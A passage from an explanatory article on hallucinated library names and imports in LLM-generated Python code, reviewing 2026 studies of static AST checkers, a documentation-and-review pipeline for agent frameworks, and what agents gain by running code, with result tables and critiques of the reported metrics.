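In one case, the grammar blocked the parameter `use_line_collection`, which the plotting library Matplotlib has since removed. The model then used only valid parameters but failed to make the plot horizontal, which the task required. The grammar can also miss wrong names, because it checks a call only if the library's name or usual abbreviation comes directly before it. It therefore missed an invented parameter of `CountVectorizer`, a class the program had imported by name.

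### Checking code against the installed library

A checker can also get its list of names from the library itself. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that imports each library a program uses and lists its public functions. The tool checks every call against this list without running the program, and replaces an unknown name with the one closest in spelling. It also adds missing imports and catches a few mismatches, such as a `.csv` file passed to a function for Excel files.

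The reported results come from 200 short Python programs that the researchers obtained by prompting GPT-5 and then curated. Of these, 161 contained an error the tool was designed to find and 39 were clean. The tool found 141 of the errors (87.6% recall) and corrected 124 (77.0%). It flagged none of the clean programs, which gives it 100% precision, but with only 39 of them, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 7%.

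| Error | Programs | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled function, such as `pd.read_exel` | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Function that doesn't suit the data | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |

Most of the errors in the sample are misspellings, which suit a tool that compares spelling. Invented names in earlier tests were spelled quite differently from the real ones, such as `get_latest_upgrade_details` for `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The paper uses invented parameters to introduce the problem, but none of the three groups consists of them. The tool can also replace one error with another. It changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, which exists, but the task required `np.mean`.

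*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) applies the same idea to code being migrated from one API to another, using a list of names from the official documentation. Like the tool from Khati and colleagues, it works on incomplete code that can't run yet.

### A pipeline for fast-changing libraries

Several of these checks can work together. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) combined documentation, compilation and a review by a language model. They focused on frameworks for building AI agents, such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, which their developers often reorganise.

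They first had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write 100 Python files for tasks based on real GitHub projects. Two people checked the imports against the documentation and found 228 errors in 84 of the files:

| Error | Number | Files affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | 81 | `ChatOpenAI` imported from `langchain.chat_models` instead of `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | 54 | AutoGen used without `import autogen` |
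| Nonexistent library, module or class | 28 | 25 | `from openai import OpenAIGym` |
| Outdated import | 17 | 17 | `import openai` instead of `from openai import OpenAI` |
| Unused import | 11 | 9 | `import requests`, never used |

The most common mistake was therefore to import a real class from the wrong place, often its old location. Completely invented names made up only 12% of the errors. Unused imports do no harm in most programs. The 84% figure also comes from frameworks chosen because they change often, so it would be much too high for a stable library such as NumPy.

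A model first lists the libraries that a task needs. The pipeline then searches the web for their documentation and extracts import lines and short examples, which a model uses to write the program. The pipeline compiles the program and installs any missing packages that it finds on PyPI, but a package's presence there doesn't show whether it is genuine or malicious. Another model compares the imports and calls with the documentation and sends corrections to the model that wrote the program. The process repeats until the reviewing model finds no errors or the pipeline reaches a set limit.

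Majdoub and colleagues compared this with a single direct prompt on 300 new tasks. Each cell shows the result for the direct prompt, then for the pipeline:

| Model | "Correct" files (%) | Library errors | Hallucinated libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 / 85 | 168 / 104 | 28 / 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 / 83 | 196 / 114 | 31 / 13 |
| Qwen3 | 67 / 82 | 212 / 122 | 37 / 18 |
| Mistral | 64 / 78 | 302 / 137 | 20 / 13 |
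| Llama 3 | 61 / 77 | 339 / 176 | 48 / 21 |

Library errors fell by 38.1–54.6%. The paper describes a correct file as one that compiles and meets the requirements for library usage, but its formula counts only compilation. Compiling a Python file finds little more than syntax errors, so `from openai import OpenAIGym` would pass. "Correct" seems to mean free of library errors, because in every version of the pipeline tested with DeepSeek-V3, the correct files and the files with a library error add up to about 300. Programs didn't have to pass tests to count as correct, so one could meet that standard and still do the wrong thing.

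Majdoub and colleagues also removed one part of the pipeline at a time, using DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | "Correct" files (%) | Library errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 83 | 114 |
| Without compilation and package installation | 81 | 132 |
| Without the reviewer | 78 | 149 |
| Without the initial list of libraries | 76 | 164 |
| Without documentation | 75 | 177 |
| Direct prompt | 71 | 196 |

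Without documentation, the pipeline was only slightly better than a direct prompt. The reviewer can hardly correct an outdated path if it learned the same one. Compilation mattered least, as expected, because it detects so little in Python. The study doesn't compare the pipeline with an ordinary coding agent that runs its own programs, so it doesn't show whether developers who already use one would benefit from such a pipeline.

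### What do agents gain by running code?

An agent that runs its code gets an error message for most nonexistent names. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of such errors, includes a program that imports from `Pillow` instead of `PIL` and stops because no module is named `Pillow`. In another example, a model added `nullable=False` to a call to `column()`, and Python reported an unexpected argument.

The agent can then look up the right name in the installed library. In Python, `dir(client)` lists an object's attribute names, and `inspect.signature` usually shows a function's parameters. Both describe the version the program will use, as do the library's source files, while the model's training data or a web page may describe a different one. It is unclear how much reading the source helps beyond running the code, because few tests measure the two separately.

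Making a failed program run is easier than making it correct. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave failed programs and their error messages to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to repair. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that solved the problem rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Adding Pyright's report didn't help, as 82.1% then ran and 48.7% solved the problem. An agent that can look things up and try several times should do better than this single repair attempt.

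Running a program checks only the lines that run. Python looks up a name when it executes the code that uses it, so a wrong name in code that handles a rare failure can go unnoticed until that failure occurs. Static analysis also checks lines that haven't run, so it is useful even for an agent that runs every program it writes.

Neither method reliably catches an existing function that is wrong for the task. In another *Delulu* example, a model wrote `endpoint(...)` where the project's code had `route(...)`. The function `endpoint` existed, and the program failed only because `endpoint` doesn't accept the `defaults` argument in the call. Without that argument, the mistake might have gone uncaught. `isNaN` in place of `isPalindrome` did go uncaught, and `np.array` in place of `np.mean` would too if the rest of the program could handle the result.

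A test can catch such a mistake only if it runs the line and compares the result with an answer that doesn't come from the same faulty code. For the C# method, a test that expects exactly "Signed-off-by: someone" would expose an inherited `Name`, but a test that checks only whether the output ends in "someone" would still pass.
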